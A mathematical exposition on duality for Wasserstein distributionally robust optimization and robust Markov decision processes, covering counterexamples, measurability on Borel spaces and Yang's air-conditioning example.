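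Let $v(\rho)$ be the infimum of $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$ over all laws $P$ with $\mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P,P)\le\rho$. A larger $\rho$ allows more laws, so $v$ is nonincreasing. The nominal law $\hat P$ satisfies the constraint for every $\rho\ge 0$, so $v(\rho)\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h]$.

For convexity, take a law $P_0$ with transport cost at most $\rho_0$, a law $P_1$ with transport cost at most $\rho_1$, and a weight $t$ between 0 and 1. For any $\eta>0$ there are couplings $\Gamma_0$ and $\Gamma_1$ that carry $\hat P$ to these laws at costs of at most $\rho_0+\eta$ and $\rho_1+\eta$. The mixture $(1-t)\Gamma_0+t\Gamma_1$ still starts from $\hat P$. It ends at $(1-t)P_0+tP_1$ and costs at most $(1-t)\rho_0+t\rho_1+\eta$. Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, the mixed law lies in the ball of budget $(1-t)\rho_0+t\rho_1$. Its expected payoff is the same mixture of the two expected payoffs, and taking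 the infimum over $P_0$ and $P_1$ gives

$$v\big((1-t)\rho_0+t\rho_1\big)\ \le\ (1-t)\,v(\rho_0)+t\,v(\rho_1).$$

The function $v$ is either finite everywhere or $-\infty$ at every positive budget. If $v$ is $-\infty$ at one budget, it is $-\infty$ at every larger one because $v$ never increases. It is also $-\infty$ at every smaller positive budget, since $v$ is convex and the smaller budget is a weighted average of 0 and the first one.

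### Two Legendre transforms

A convex function is determined by the straight lines that lie below its graph. For each $\lambda\ge0$, let

$$\varphi(\lambda)=\inf_{\rho\ge0}\{v(\rho)+\lambda\rho\}.$$

This is the height at which the highest line of slope $-\lambda$ below the graph of $v$ meets the vertical axis. Up to signs, $\varphi$ is the Legendre transform of $v$. Inserting the definition of $v$ gives

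$$\varphi(\lambda)=\inf_{\rho\ge0}\ \inf_{P:\ \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P,P)\le\rho}\{\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\lambda\rho\}=\inf_P\{\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P,P)\}.$$

The second equality holds because, for a given law $P$, the smallest budget that admits it is its own transport cost. The constraint has disappeared, and a penalty on transport has taken its place. The transport cost is itself an infimum over couplings, so the two infima merge into one over all couplings $\Gamma$ that start from $\hat P$ and end anywhere:

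$$\varphi(\lambda)=\inf_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat s,s')\sim\Gamma}\big[h(s')+\lambda\,c(\hat s,s')\big].$$

The next step recovers $v$ from $\varphi$. Suppose $v$ is finite. At any $\rho>0$ a finite convex function has a supporting line, which touches the graph there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Since $v$ never increases, the slope of this line is $-\lambda^*$ for some $\lambda^*\ge0$, and by definition its height at $\rho$ is $\varphi(\lambda^*)-\lambda^*\rho$. The lines for other multipliers are no higher at $\rho$. Hence

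$$v(\rho)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\{\varphi(\lambda)-\lambda\rho\}\qquad\text{for every }\rho>0.$$

If $v$ is $-\infty$ at positive budgets, then $\varphi$ is $-\infty$ for every $\lambda$, and the equation still holds.

For the robot, minimising $1-\sqrt{2\rho}+5\rho$ over $\rho$ gives $\varphi(5)=0.9$. The line $0.9-5\rho$ touches the graph of $v$ at $\rho=0.02$, where its height is 0.8. At smaller budgets the touching lines are steeper, and at $\rho=0$ there is none. The dual value there is still the correct 1, but it is reached only in the limit as $\lambda\to\infty$.

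A forbidden move has infinite cost, so its penalty at $\lambda=0$ is $0\cdot\infty$, which must be defined. Zhang and colleagues set this product to $\infty$, so that a zero multiplier removes the penalty on permitted moves but still rules out forbidden ones. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same rule in a duality theorem for several transport costs at once, each with its own budget and multiplier.

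### Moving the infimum inside the expectation

The formula for $\varphi$ still contains a search over couplings. The last step replaces it with a separate search from each starting state:

$$\inf_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Gamma}\big[h(s')+\lambda c(\hat s,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(h(s')+\lambda c(\hat s,s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the interchangeability principle. On a finite space it holds because each row of the coupling can send its probability to the minimizing destination. The left side is never below the right, because no coupling can achieve a value from $\hat s$ below the infimum at $\hat s$. Equality requires a coupling that comes close to the infimum from almost every starting state at once. For the robot at $\lambda=5$, moving from $\hat s$ to the ledge gives $5\hat s$ and staying gives 1, so the minimizing rule is to move if $\hat s<0.2$. Its average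 is $\int_0^{0.2}5s\,ds+0.8=0.9$, which agrees with $\varphi(5)$.

Let $\psi(\lambda)$ be the right-hand side. If $\psi=\varphi$ at every $\lambda>0$, substituting $\psi$ into the formula for $v$ gives the dual identity at every positive budget. Zhang and colleagues show that the converse also holds. If the identity is true at every $\rho>0$, then $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have the same Legendre transform. Both are concave and upper semicontinuous (they never jump downwards in a limit), and the transform determines such a function, so $\varphi=\psi$. So no weaker condition gives the identity at all positive budgets. If the principle fails at some $\lambda$ although $\psi$ exists, then $\psi(\lambda)<\varphi(\lambda)$, and the dual value is too low at some budget.

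Two properties of the state space together guarantee the principle. One is measurable projection, which ensures that the right-hand side exists. The infimum at $\hat s$ is below a level $\alpha$ exactly when some $s'$ has $h(s')+\lambda c(\hat s,s')<\alpha$, so the set of such $\hat s$ is the projection of a set of pairs $(\hat s,s')$ onto the first coordinate. The projection of a measurable set may not be measurable. For example, let the state space be the interval $[0,1]$ together with a copy, directly above it, of a non-measurable subset $N$. Let the nominal law be uniform on the interval, and let the payoff be 0 on the interval and $-1$ on the copy. The transport cost is 0 for moving straight up and 1 for every other move. For $\lambda>0$, the infimum is $-1$ exactly at the starting points in $N$, so its expectation depends on the probability of $N$, which is undefined.

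The proof uses measurable selection to construct the near-optimal coupling. It divides the starting states into bands on which the infimum lies between $n\eta$ and $(n+1)\eta$. For each band, measurable selection gives a coupling that sends the band's states only to destinations where payoff plus penalty is below $(n+1)\eta$. Where the infimum is $-\infty$, it gives a coupling that sends states only to destinations where payoff plus penalty is below $-M$, for a large $M$. Joining these couplings gives a single coupling that is within $\eta$ of the infimum wherever the infimum is finite. Letting $\eta$ shrink and $M$ grow then proves equality.

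The usual selection theorems assign a single destination to each state. Zhang and colleagues need only a weaker form of selection, because a coupling may spread a state's probability over several good destinations. They prove that projection and this weaker form of selection are together equivalent to interchangeability for all functions of the form $h+\lambda c$.

Both properties hold on every Polish space with its Borel sets. A space is Polish if some metric makes it complete and separable, as with $\mathbb{R}^n$ and the space of continuous paths. The Borel sets are the sets built from open sets by countable set operations. The properties also hold whenever the nominal law is concentrated on finitely many points, as an empirical law is, because every set then has a probability. Failures like the one above are unlikely in applications.

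Since $h$ need only be measurable, the theorem also covers safety constraints. Suppose the agent must stay in a safe region with probability at least $1-\beta$ under every law in the ball. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to a condition on the nominal law alone. The budget must not exceed the minimum transport cost of placing probability $\beta$ outside the region. For the robot and $\beta=0.2$, the limit is $0.2^2/2=0.02$.

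### What earlier proofs required

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, centre the ball on $N$ equally weighted samples. A coupling then splits into $N$ conditional distributions, one for each sample, describing where that sample's probability moves. Only the limit on average displacement links these distributions, and a known duality theorem for problems with constraints on averages applies. Under convexity assumptions, the search over next states then becomes a finite convex program. According to the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and Guan (2018) prove their theorem with similar tools.

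Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, wanted a theorem for random processes in continuous time, where one "state" is a whole path. They apply it to bound an insurer's probability of ruin when Brownian motion is used in place of the real reserve process. They approximate the Polish space by a growing sequence of compact subsets, which lets them use duality theory for infinite-dimensional vector spaces. The payoff must be lower semicontinuous, so that it takes the lower value at a jump (this is equivalent to their condition that the loss they maximise is upper semicontinuous). *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) restates their result for costs that may be infinite, and notes that weak duality holds without semicontinuity of the payoff.

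Gao and Kleywegt build nearly worst laws directly by mixing the near-optimal moves at multipliers slightly above and slightly below the best one, $\lambda^*$. They choose the mixture so that it uses the budget exactly, as in the three-state problem with multipliers 5.9 and 6.1. When $\lambda^*$ is the smallest multiplier with a finite dual value, they cannot use a lower one, so they mix in moves to very distant states instead.

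| Theorem | Transport cost | Payoff | Nominal law | State space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | norm of the displacement | minimum of finitely many convex functions | empirical | closed convex subset of $\mathbb{R}^n$ |
| Zhao and Guan | continuous | bounded | empirical | compact and convex |
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous | lower semicontinuous, integrable | any Borel law | Polish |
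| Gao and Kleywegt, 2016 | distance to the power $p$ | lower semicontinuous | any with a finite $p$-th moment | Polish |
| Zhang and colleagues | measurable | measurable | any, given interchangeability | any, given interchangeability |

Zhang and colleagues say that the 2023 journal version of Gao and Kleywegt's paper covers arbitrary payoffs. Blanchet and Murthy question the 2016 version because its proof appears to require closed balls to be compact, which is true in $\mathbb{R}^n$ but not in spaces of paths. Their doubt therefore doesn't affect an agent whose states are positions or temperatures.

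The condition on the payoff matters more in dynamic programming, because the payoff contains a value function that the agent has not yet computed. The shape of the value function is rarely known in advance, and maximising over actions can create jumps. A theorem without a shape condition can be applied at every stage. The narrower assumptions of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn have the advantage of giving a convex program that standard software can solve.

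### Finite values and worst laws

Equality alone does not make the worst-case value finite, nor does it guarantee that any law attains it. Finiteness depends on how fast the payoff falls far from the nominal states. For costs $c=d^p$ on an unbounded space, Gao and Kleywegt define a growth rate, which for payoffs is

$$\kappa=\limsup_{d(s,s_0)\to\infty}\frac{h(s_0)-h(s)}{d(s,s_0)^p}.$$

The choice of the reference state $s_0$ does not affect $\kappa$. A multiplier below $\kappa$ is too small to offset the drop in value from very long moves, so the inner infimum is $-\infty$. If $\kappa=\infty$, this is true of every multiplier, and Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst-case value and the dual value are both $-\infty$ at every positive radius.

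An example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn shows how the worst-case expected payoff can be unbounded below. All nominal probability is at 0 on the real line, with $h(s)=-s^2$ and $p=1$. Moving probability $\varepsilon/R$ to the point $R$ gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ from the nominal one, whatever $R$ is. The expected payoff is then $-\varepsilon R$, which falls without limit as $R$ grows. With $p=2$, the same payoff has $\kappa=1$. The inner infimum is 0 for $\lambda\ge1$ and $-\infty$ for smaller $\lambda$, so the dual value is $-\rho$, attained at $\lambda=1$. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the order $p$ should be high enough to keep $\kappa$ finite. In a discounted problem with bounded rewards, values are bounded, so $\kappa$ is at most zero for every $p$.

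Heavy tails can also leave $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$ undefined for some laws in the ball, because the gains and the losses both have infinite expectation. Blanchet and Murthy show that the agent can ignore these laws, because for each one the ball contains another law whose expected gains are finite and whose expected losses are at least as large.

The worst-case value can be finite without any law attaining it. With all nominal probability again at 0 and $p=1$, let $h(s)=-\max(0,s-1)$. Moving probability $1/k$ to the point $\varepsilon k$ has transport cost $\varepsilon$ and, for large $k$, yields $-\varepsilon+1/k$, so the worst-case value is at most $-\varepsilon$. The dual function is $-\lambda\varepsilon$ for $\lambda\ge1$ and $-\infty$ for $\lambda<1$, so the value is exactly $-\varepsilon$. But $h(s)>-|s|$ at every $s\ne0$, so every allowed law other than the nominal one has an expected payoff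 strictly above $-\varepsilon$, and the nominal law yields 0. Laws whose expected payoffs approach $-\varepsilon$ place less and less probability further and further away. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who give this example, show that under their assumptions a worst law exists if the state space is compact or the payoff is convex. For lower semicontinuous payoffs on $\mathbb{R}^n$, Gao and Kleywegt show that one exists whenever some optimal multiplier is strictly above $\kappa$. In this example, the only optimal multiplier equals $\kappa=1$.

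Jumps in the payoff can have the same effect even when positions move only a short distance. Suppose the robot is still safe exactly on the ledge and fails only beyond it, so that the payoff is no longer lower semicontinuous. A law can then lower the expected payoff only by moving positions past the ledge, slightly farther than before. At $\rho=0.02$, the worst-case value and the dual value are both still 0.8, but no law attains this value. This hardly matters for planning, where the agent uses only the value, but a stress test has to use a nearly worst model instead of the worst one.

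### The Bellman recursion on Borel spaces

In a Markov decision process, the identity must hold at each stage for the payoff produced by the previous stage. This raises a measurability problem, because maximising a Borel measurable function of state and action over actions can give a value function that is not Borel measurable, in which case the next expectation needs justification.

Zhang and colleagues resolve this for a finite horizon $T$. States and actions lie in Borel spaces, which are Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces, and the transport cost is $d(x,y)^p$ with $1\le p<\infty$. The radius may vary, so the budget is $\rho(s,a)$. With $V_{T+1}=0$, rewards $r_t(s,a)$ and no discounting, the claim is that the values defined by the robust Bellman equation satisfy its dual form at every stage:

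$$V_t(s)=\sup_{a,\ \lambda\ge0}\Big\{r_t(s,a)-\lambda\rho(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(V_{t+1}(s')+\lambda\,d(\hat s,s')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The value functions are upper semianalytic, which places them in a class slightly larger than the Borel functions. A set is analytic if it is the projection of a Borel set in a product of two Borel spaces, and a function is upper semianalytic if, for every $\alpha$, the set where it exceeds $\alpha$ is analytic. (Zhang and colleagues minimise costs, so their value functions are lower semianalytic.) Maximising an upper semianalytic function over actions gives another upper semianalytic function, because the states from which some action yields more than $\alpha$ form the projection of a set of state-action pairs, and the projection of an analytic set is analytic. Analytic sets also have a probability under every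 law, once the law is extended to assign zero to all subsets of its null sets. An upper semianalytic value function that is bounded above therefore has an expectation under every law in the ball.

The induction runs backwards from $V_{T+1}=0$. At each step, we assume that $V_{t+1}$ is upper semianalytic and bounded above, and fix a state and an action. The interchangeability principle holds for the payoff $V_{t+1}$ even if it is not Borel. For each destination $s'$, the sum $V_{t+1}(s')+\lambda d(\hat s,s')^p$ is continuous in $\hat s$, so its infimum over $s'$ is upper semicontinuous and therefore Borel. To find a near-optimal coupling, we choose a compact set that holds almost all the nominal probability, which is possible on a Borel space. We cut this set into finitely many small cells and send each cell to a single destination that is nearly optimal for one of its points. By continuity,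 that destination is nearly optimal for the whole cell. The remaining probability stays in place. Since the budget is positive, the identity then holds for this state and action.

We still need to check that $V_t$ is in the same class. The inner infimum is a Borel function of $\hat s$, and its expectation under a Borel measurable nominal kernel is upper semianalytic in $(s,a)$. Adding an upper semianalytic reward and subtracting $\lambda$ times a lower semianalytic budget preserves upper semianalyticity, as does taking the supremum over actions and multipliers. If the rewards are bounded above, then so is every term, and hence $V_t$, so the induction continues.

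The argument uses the dual form because the original recursion takes an infimum over uncountably many laws inside the supremum over actions, and such an infimum may not preserve upper semianalyticity. The dual replaces this infimum with a supremum over $\lambda$, which preserves upper semianalyticity, and an infimum over next states, which also preserves it because the distance is continuous.

The proof covers only finite horizons, but it extends to an infinite horizon if rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1. The finite-horizon values then converge uniformly as the horizon grows. Uniform limits of upper semianalytic functions are upper semianalytic, so the one-step identity applies to the limit.

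Stronger assumptions give more regular value functions. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* assumes compact state and action spaces and ambiguity sets that vary continuously with state and action. The one-step robust value is then continuous by Berge's maximum theorem, which gives conditions under which an optimal value depends continuously on its parameters. A companion theorem shows that a worst law can be chosen for each state and action in a Borel measurable way, which the general argument does not provide. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) similarly shows that the robust Bellman operator maps bounded continuous functions to bounded continuous functions, and obtains the infinite-horizon value from Banach's fixed-point theorem.

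Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, notes that work on general spaces lets the choice of adverse laws over time be random and depend on the whole history, while work on finite spaces usually restricts it to deterministic rules based on the current state. Ramani allows the broader class of choices and proves statistical guarantees using general properties of the distance between laws, without a dual.

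### A budget of zero

The proof uses $\rho>0$ to recover $v$ from $\varphi$, and the identity can fail at $\rho=0$. Zhang and colleagues give an example on the real line with $c(x,y)=|x-y|$. The nominal law puts all its probability at 0, where the payoff is 0, and the payoff is $-1$ everywhere else. When $\rho=0$, the ball contains only the nominal law, so the worst-case value is 0. In the dual, moving to a nonzero point close enough to 0 gives payoff $-1$ with an arbitrarily small penalty, so the inner infimum is $-1$ for every $\lambda$ and the dual value is $-1$.

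At any positive budget $\rho$, the dual value equals the worst-case value of $-1$, because moving all the probability to the point $\rho$ uses exactly the budget and yields $-1$. At zero budget, the worst-case value is 0, but the dual value is still $-1$ because it is continuous in the budget down to zero.

Zhang and colleagues rule out such a jump by limiting how much the payoff can fall for a given transport cost. Suppose there is a continuous concave function $\omega$ with $\omega(0)=0$ and

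$$h(\hat s)-h(s')\ \le\ \omega\big(c(\hat s,s')\big)$$

for every destination $s'$ at finite cost and almost every nominal state $\hat s$. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss in payoff is then at most $\omega$ of the average cost. So $v(\rho)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h]-\omega(\rho)$, which tends to the nominal expectation as $\rho$ shrinks. The Lipschitz bound for finite spaces is the case $\omega(x)=Lx$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Near the ledge, the robot's payoff falls by 1 over a negligible distance, yet $1-\sqrt{2\rho}$ still tends to 1, because the nominal law gives little probability to positions that close.

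Equality at zero budget can also fail when the payoff falls rapidly at infinity. With the payoff $-s^2$, order $p=1$ and all nominal probability at 0, the value at zero budget is 0 but the dual value is $-\infty$. Gao and Kleywegt prove equality at zero budget for lower semicontinuous payoffs with finite $\kappa$.

An agent that wants no protection at some state can use the nominal expectation there, but the jump also affects agents with small positive budgets. One reason to use a Wasserstein ball is that its radius can shrink as data accumulate, so that the robust value approaches the true one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use versions of these two examples to show that this convergence can fail. The true law puts all its mass at 0, so a single sample estimates it perfectly. Yet the worst-case value is $-1$ in one example and $-\infty$ in the other for every positive radius. The dual computes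 these values correctly, and convergence fails because such payoffs are combined with this ball.

### Balls of infinite order

The distance $W_\infty$ limits the longest move instead of the average one. A law is in the ball of radius $\rho$ if, for every $\eta>0$, some coupling carries $\hat P$ to it with probability zero of moving further than $\rho+\eta$. Replacing distance with a general cost $c$ limits the maximum transport cost. The cost of a mixture of two laws is now bounded by the larger of their costs, not by the average, so the worst-case value need not be convex in $\rho$, and the two Legendre transforms no longer recover it.

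Since no budget is shared between starting states, one would expect a formula without a multiplier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P}\Big[\inf\{h(s'):\ c(\hat s,s')\le\rho\}\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues assume an interchangeability condition and prove the version with strict inequalities, in which both the maximum cost of the law and the cost of each move must be below $\rho$. The formula can fail if "below $\rho$" is replaced by "at most $\rho$". Their counterexample uses the unit square, with the nominal law uniform on the left edge and a payoff of $-1$ on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. Staying in place costs 0, a move between two points at the same height costs 101 plus the horizontal distance, and a move that changes height costs 100 plus the horizontal and vertical distances. This cost is a metric because any two distinct points are between 100 and 102 apart.

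Let $\rho=101$. Crossing the square horizontally has transport cost 102, and crossing with a change of height $\delta>0$ has transport cost $101+\delta$. Both exceed $\rho$, so no starting point can reach the right edge within the limit, and the formula gives 0.

But the uniform law on the right edge lies in the ball. We can divide the left edge into an even number of intervals of length $\delta$, pair neighbouring intervals, and move each interval to the right edge at its partner's height. Every point changes height by $\delta$, and the resulting law on the right edge is uniform. The maximum cost is $101+\delta$, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, so the infimum of the maximum cost over couplings is exactly 101, although no coupling attains it. The true worst-case value is $-1$.

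This error is more dangerous than the one at zero budget. There the dual value was too low, the only kind of error weak duality allows, whereas here the formula gives a higher value than the worst law does. If the average cost is instead limited to 101, with the same space and payoff, the dual gives the correct value of $-1$. The dual function is then $-101\lambda+\min(0,\,-1+101\lambda)$, which reaches this maximum at $\lambda=1/101$. The inner infimum accounts for moves whose cost is arbitrarily close to 101, whether or not any move costs exactly that.

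The formula for the longest move is correct if the space is Polish and the cost is finite and continuous. If the maximum costs of a sequence of couplings approach $\rho$, some subsequence converges to a coupling of the same starting and final laws, because those laws are fixed and the space is Polish. Continuity then keeps the maximum cost of the limit at or below $\rho$. In the counterexample, the swaps converge to the horizontal crossing, but the cost jumps from 101 to 102 in the limit. Lower semicontinuity of the cost would suffice to prevent this jump.

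## Air conditioning: a ball around a distribution of transition matrices

The duality theorem holds on any Polish space, so it also covers distributions over things other than next states. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, 2017) applies it to distributions over parameter vectors, each of which lists the transition probabilities and rewards of all actions in one state. Yang's example is an air conditioner whose users have uncertain habits and preferences. The agent has several sampled parameter vectors but does not know how likely each kind of behaviour is.

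The ball in Yang's letter is around a distribution of transition matrices, so moving probability makes some other matrix more likely. Zhu and colleagues present the letter as a result about balls around next-state laws, a different model in which moving probability makes the room more likely to reach some other temperature.

The model belongs to a line of work that treats the parameters as random. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) assumes that the parameters follow an unknown distribution, maximises expected performance under the worst candidate distribution, and allows constraints on features of the distribution such as its mean and variance. Yang uses a Wasserstein ball instead, which suits cases with too little data to estimate such moments.

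### The dual Bellman equation

Fix a stage $t$ and a state $s$. A parameter vector $x=(P,r)$ holds a next-state law $P(\cdot\mid a)$ and a reward $r(a)$ for each action $a$. The agent randomises, taking action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and the payoff under $x$ is

$$H_\pi(x)=\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[r(a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

Let $\hat\mu$ be the nominal distribution of $x$, let $d$ be a distance between parameter vectors, and let $\rho=\varepsilon^p$ as before (Yang writes $\theta$ for the radius). The robust Bellman equation is

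$$V_t(s)=\max_\pi\ \inf_{\mu:\ W_p(\hat\mu,\mu)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[H_\pi(x)].$$

For a fixed $\pi$, this is the familiar inner minimisation with $x$ in place of the next state. Yang derives weak duality from Kantorovich's theorem, which expresses the transport cost as a supremum over pairs of functions. It implies that every $\mu$ in the ball satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\varphi(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim\hat\mu}\Big[\inf_x\big(d(x,\hat x)^p-\varphi(x)\big)\Big]\le\rho$$

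for every integrable function $\varphi$. Set $\varphi=-H_\pi/\lambda$ and multiply by $\lambda>0$. The inequality becomes a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}_\mu[H_\pi]$, and the theorem of Gao and Kleywegt shows that the best such bound is exact. Their growth condition holds for every $p\ge1$ because $H_\pi$ is linear in $x$. Hence

$$V_t(s)=\max_{\pi,\ \lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim\hat\mu}\Big[\inf_x\big(H_\pi(x)+\lambda\,d(x,\hat x)^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

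The expression in braces is jointly concave in $\pi$ and $\lambda$. For fixed $x$ and $\hat x$, the sum $H_\pi(x)+\lambda d(x,\hat x)^p$ is linear in $(\pi,\lambda)$, since $H_\pi(x)$ is a weighted sum of the action probabilities and $\lambda$ multiplies a constant. An infimum of linear functions is concave, and averaging over $\hat x$ and subtracting $\lambda\rho$ preserve concavity. The max-min therefore becomes the maximisation of one concave function over a convex set, where every local maximum is global. No assumption about the shape of the parameter set or the distance is needed.

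As a small example, suppose that each of two actions leads to either a comfortable room, with reward 1, or an uncomfortable one, with reward 0. The nominal distribution puts all its mass on a single parameter vector, in which both actions succeed with probability 0.8. The distance between two parameter vectors is the sum of the absolute changes in the two success probabilities, with $p=1$ and $\rho=0.2$. Let $m$ be the larger of the agent's two action probabilities. The dual expression rises with $\lambda$ up to $\lambda=m$. Beyond that point, no change of parameters lowers the expected reward by more than the penalty it adds, so the expression is $0.8-0.2\lambda$. Its maximum over $\lambda$ is $0.8-0.2m$. An agent that mixes the two actions equally is guaranteed 0.7, while one that commits to a single action is guaranteed only 0.6, because the worst case uses the entire radius to lower that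 action's success probability.

Randomising helps here because the two actions share one ball. In the three-state problem, each action had its own ball, and a single action was enough.

The guarantee of 0.7 also depends on the adversary not knowing which action was taken when it chooses $\mu$. Yang's formal definition of the game lets the choice of $\mu$ depend on the action just taken. Such an adversary could use the whole budget on that action, and mixing would again guarantee only 0.6. But the Bellman equation takes one infimum for the entire sum over actions, so there the adversary knows $\pi$ but not the action. The dual solves this version of the problem.

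### One problem per sample

Suppose the nominal distribution gives weight $1/N$ to each of $N$ sampled parameter vectors $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_N$. The dual becomes

$$V_t(s)=\max_{\pi,\ \lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\inf_x\big(H_\pi(x)+\lambda\,d(x,\hat x_i)^p\big)\Big\}.$$

For fixed $\pi$ and $\lambda$, the dual contains $N$ separate minimisations over vectors with finitely many entries. With 21 temperatures and two actions, each vector has 44 entries, 42 for transition probabilities and two for rewards. Each minimisation uses only its own sample, so the dual suits distributed computation, as Yang points out.

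Yang gives a second form for solvers that handle the whole problem at once:

$$V_t(s)=\max_\pi\ \inf_{x_1,\dots,x_N}\Big\{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H_\pi(x_i):\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d(x_i,\hat x_i)^p\le\rho\Big\}.$$

In this form each sample moves as a whole to one new point, whereas in the three-state problem the worst law had to split the probability at state 2. The difference comes from convexity. If a worst distribution divides the mass of a sample between $x'$ and $x''$, in proportions $q$ and $1-q$, we can replace the two points by their average $qx'+(1-q)x''$. The payoff stays the same because $H_\pi$ is linear, and the transport cost does not rise if $d(\cdot,\hat x_i)^p$ is convex. If the parameter set is also convex, the average is an admissible parameter vector, so splitting the mass has no advantage over moving it whole. This argument does not apply to the three-state problem, because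 states 1 and 2 have no such average.

Without a convex parameter set, the second, one-point form can be wrong. Suppose a cooling unit's success probability is either 0.8 (sound) or 0.2 (faulty). There is one sample, at 0.8, with $p=1$ and $\rho=0.3$. Moving the whole sample to 0.2 covers a distance of 0.6, which exceeds the radius, so the one-point form gives 0.8. But the distribution that puts half its mass on each value lies in the ball and gives 0.5. The dual expression, $-0.3\lambda+\min(0.8,\ 0.2+0.6\lambda)$, has the correct maximum of 0.5.

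Yang uses convexity without listing it as an assumption. To prove the second form, Yang chooses the points $x_i$ first and then maximises over $\pi$ and $\lambda$, but this exchange of minimum and maximum generally fails without convexity. Gao and Kleywegt state the condition explicitly. In terms of payoffs, one point per sample suffices if the payoff, the set and the transport cost are all convex. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn likewise find that one point per sample suffices when the loss is a single concave function.

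The worst distribution is also easy to construct from the best $\pi$ and $\lambda$. The agent solves each sample's problem separately and puts weight $1/N$ on each solution. If the transport cost is a squared Euclidean distance and $\lambda>0$, each problem has a unique solution. With $p=1$, a problem may have several solutions, and the agent then has to choose among them so that the average transport cost meets the budget.

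### The air-conditioning experiment

Yang's simulated room has 21 possible temperatures, from 18 to 23 °C in steps of 0.25 °C. The agent chooses whether the air conditioner is on or off 12 times, at five-minute intervals. The next temperature is a weighted average of the current one and a level that depends on whether the unit is running, plus a random disturbance. Users are happiest at 20.5 °C, and their dissatisfaction grows exponentially with distance from that temperature. The reward also subtracts the cost of electricity, with a random weight.

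Yang generates the samples by raising the largest entry in each column of the transition matrix by a normally distributed amount, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01, and rescaling the other entries. The users' base level of satisfaction and the weight on energy cost also vary from sample to sample. In the transport cost, a difference in rewards has a thousandth of the weight of a difference in transition probabilities.

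When the room starts at 21 °C, the standard policy's worst-case reward is 21% lower than the robust policy's. At a radius of 0.1, the robust policy brings the room to 20.5 °C even under the worst distribution, but the standard policy does not.

The robust policy has the highest worst-case reward by construction, so only the size of the gap between the two policies is informative. Yang measures this gap under the worst distribution in the ball, not on new data. The letter also does not compare the policies under the nominal distribution, so readers cannot tell how much reward the robust policy loses on ordinary days.

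The choice of distance is also doubtful, because it compares transition probabilities entry by entry. Moving 0.1 of probability from 20.5 to 20.75 °C counts as the same distance as moving it from 20.5 to 23 °C, so the worst case can send probability straight to the worst temperature on the list. The ball ignores distances between temperatures, which were the main reason for using Wasserstein balls of next-state laws. One remedy is to define $d$ as the sum, over actions, of the $W_1$ distances between next-state laws (plus a term for the rewards). That distance is convex in $x$, so one point per sample would still be enough.

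### How the value depends on the radius

Yang gives the rate at which the value changes with the radius, which has the same form as in the three-state problem:

$$\frac{\partial V_t(s)}{\partial\varepsilon}=-p\,\varepsilon^{p-1}\lambda^*_{t,s},$$

where $\lambda^*_{t,s}$ is the best multiplier at that stage and state. The agent now chooses $\pi$ as well, but by the envelope theorem small adjustments of $\pi$ at an optimum have no first-order effect on the value.

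This formula holds the next-stage values $V_{t+1}$ fixed. If the radius grows at every stage, those values fall too. Where the derivatives exist, the full effect is

$$\frac{dV_t(s)}{d\varepsilon}=-p\,\varepsilon^{p-1}\lambda^*_{t,s}+\sum_{s'}P^*(s'\mid s)\,\frac{dV_{t+1}(s')}{d\varepsilon},$$

where $P^*(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ under the best $\pi$ and the worst distribution. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the expected sum of Yang's terms over all remaining stages. If each of the 12 stages had a term of $-0.5$, widening every ball by 0.01 would lower the first-stage value by about 0.06, whereas Yang's formula alone gives 0.005. Yang recommends the derivative as a way to choose a radius without solving the problem for many values. For a radius common to all stages, the agent needs the full sum.

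### Only the mean matters

Grand-Clément's November 2026 notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that if the transition matrices in different periods are independent, their distribution affects each policy's return only through its mean. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and one transition probability per period, and under independence the expectation of this product is the product of the expectations.

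Let $\bar{\mathcal P}$ be the set of mean matrices of the distributions in the ball. If $\bar{\mathcal P}$ is compact and convex, Grand-Clément proves that the problem has the same value as an ordinary robust Markov decision process with ambiguity set $\bar{\mathcal P}$. One stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, and it makes no difference whether the adverse distribution stays fixed or changes from period to period. The set $\bar{\mathcal P}$ is rectangular by state, meaning that the transition probabilities for different actions in one state may depend on each other but not on those in other states. Conversely, any robust problem with a set of this kind is a special case of the distributional problem where each distribution puts all its mass on one matrix.

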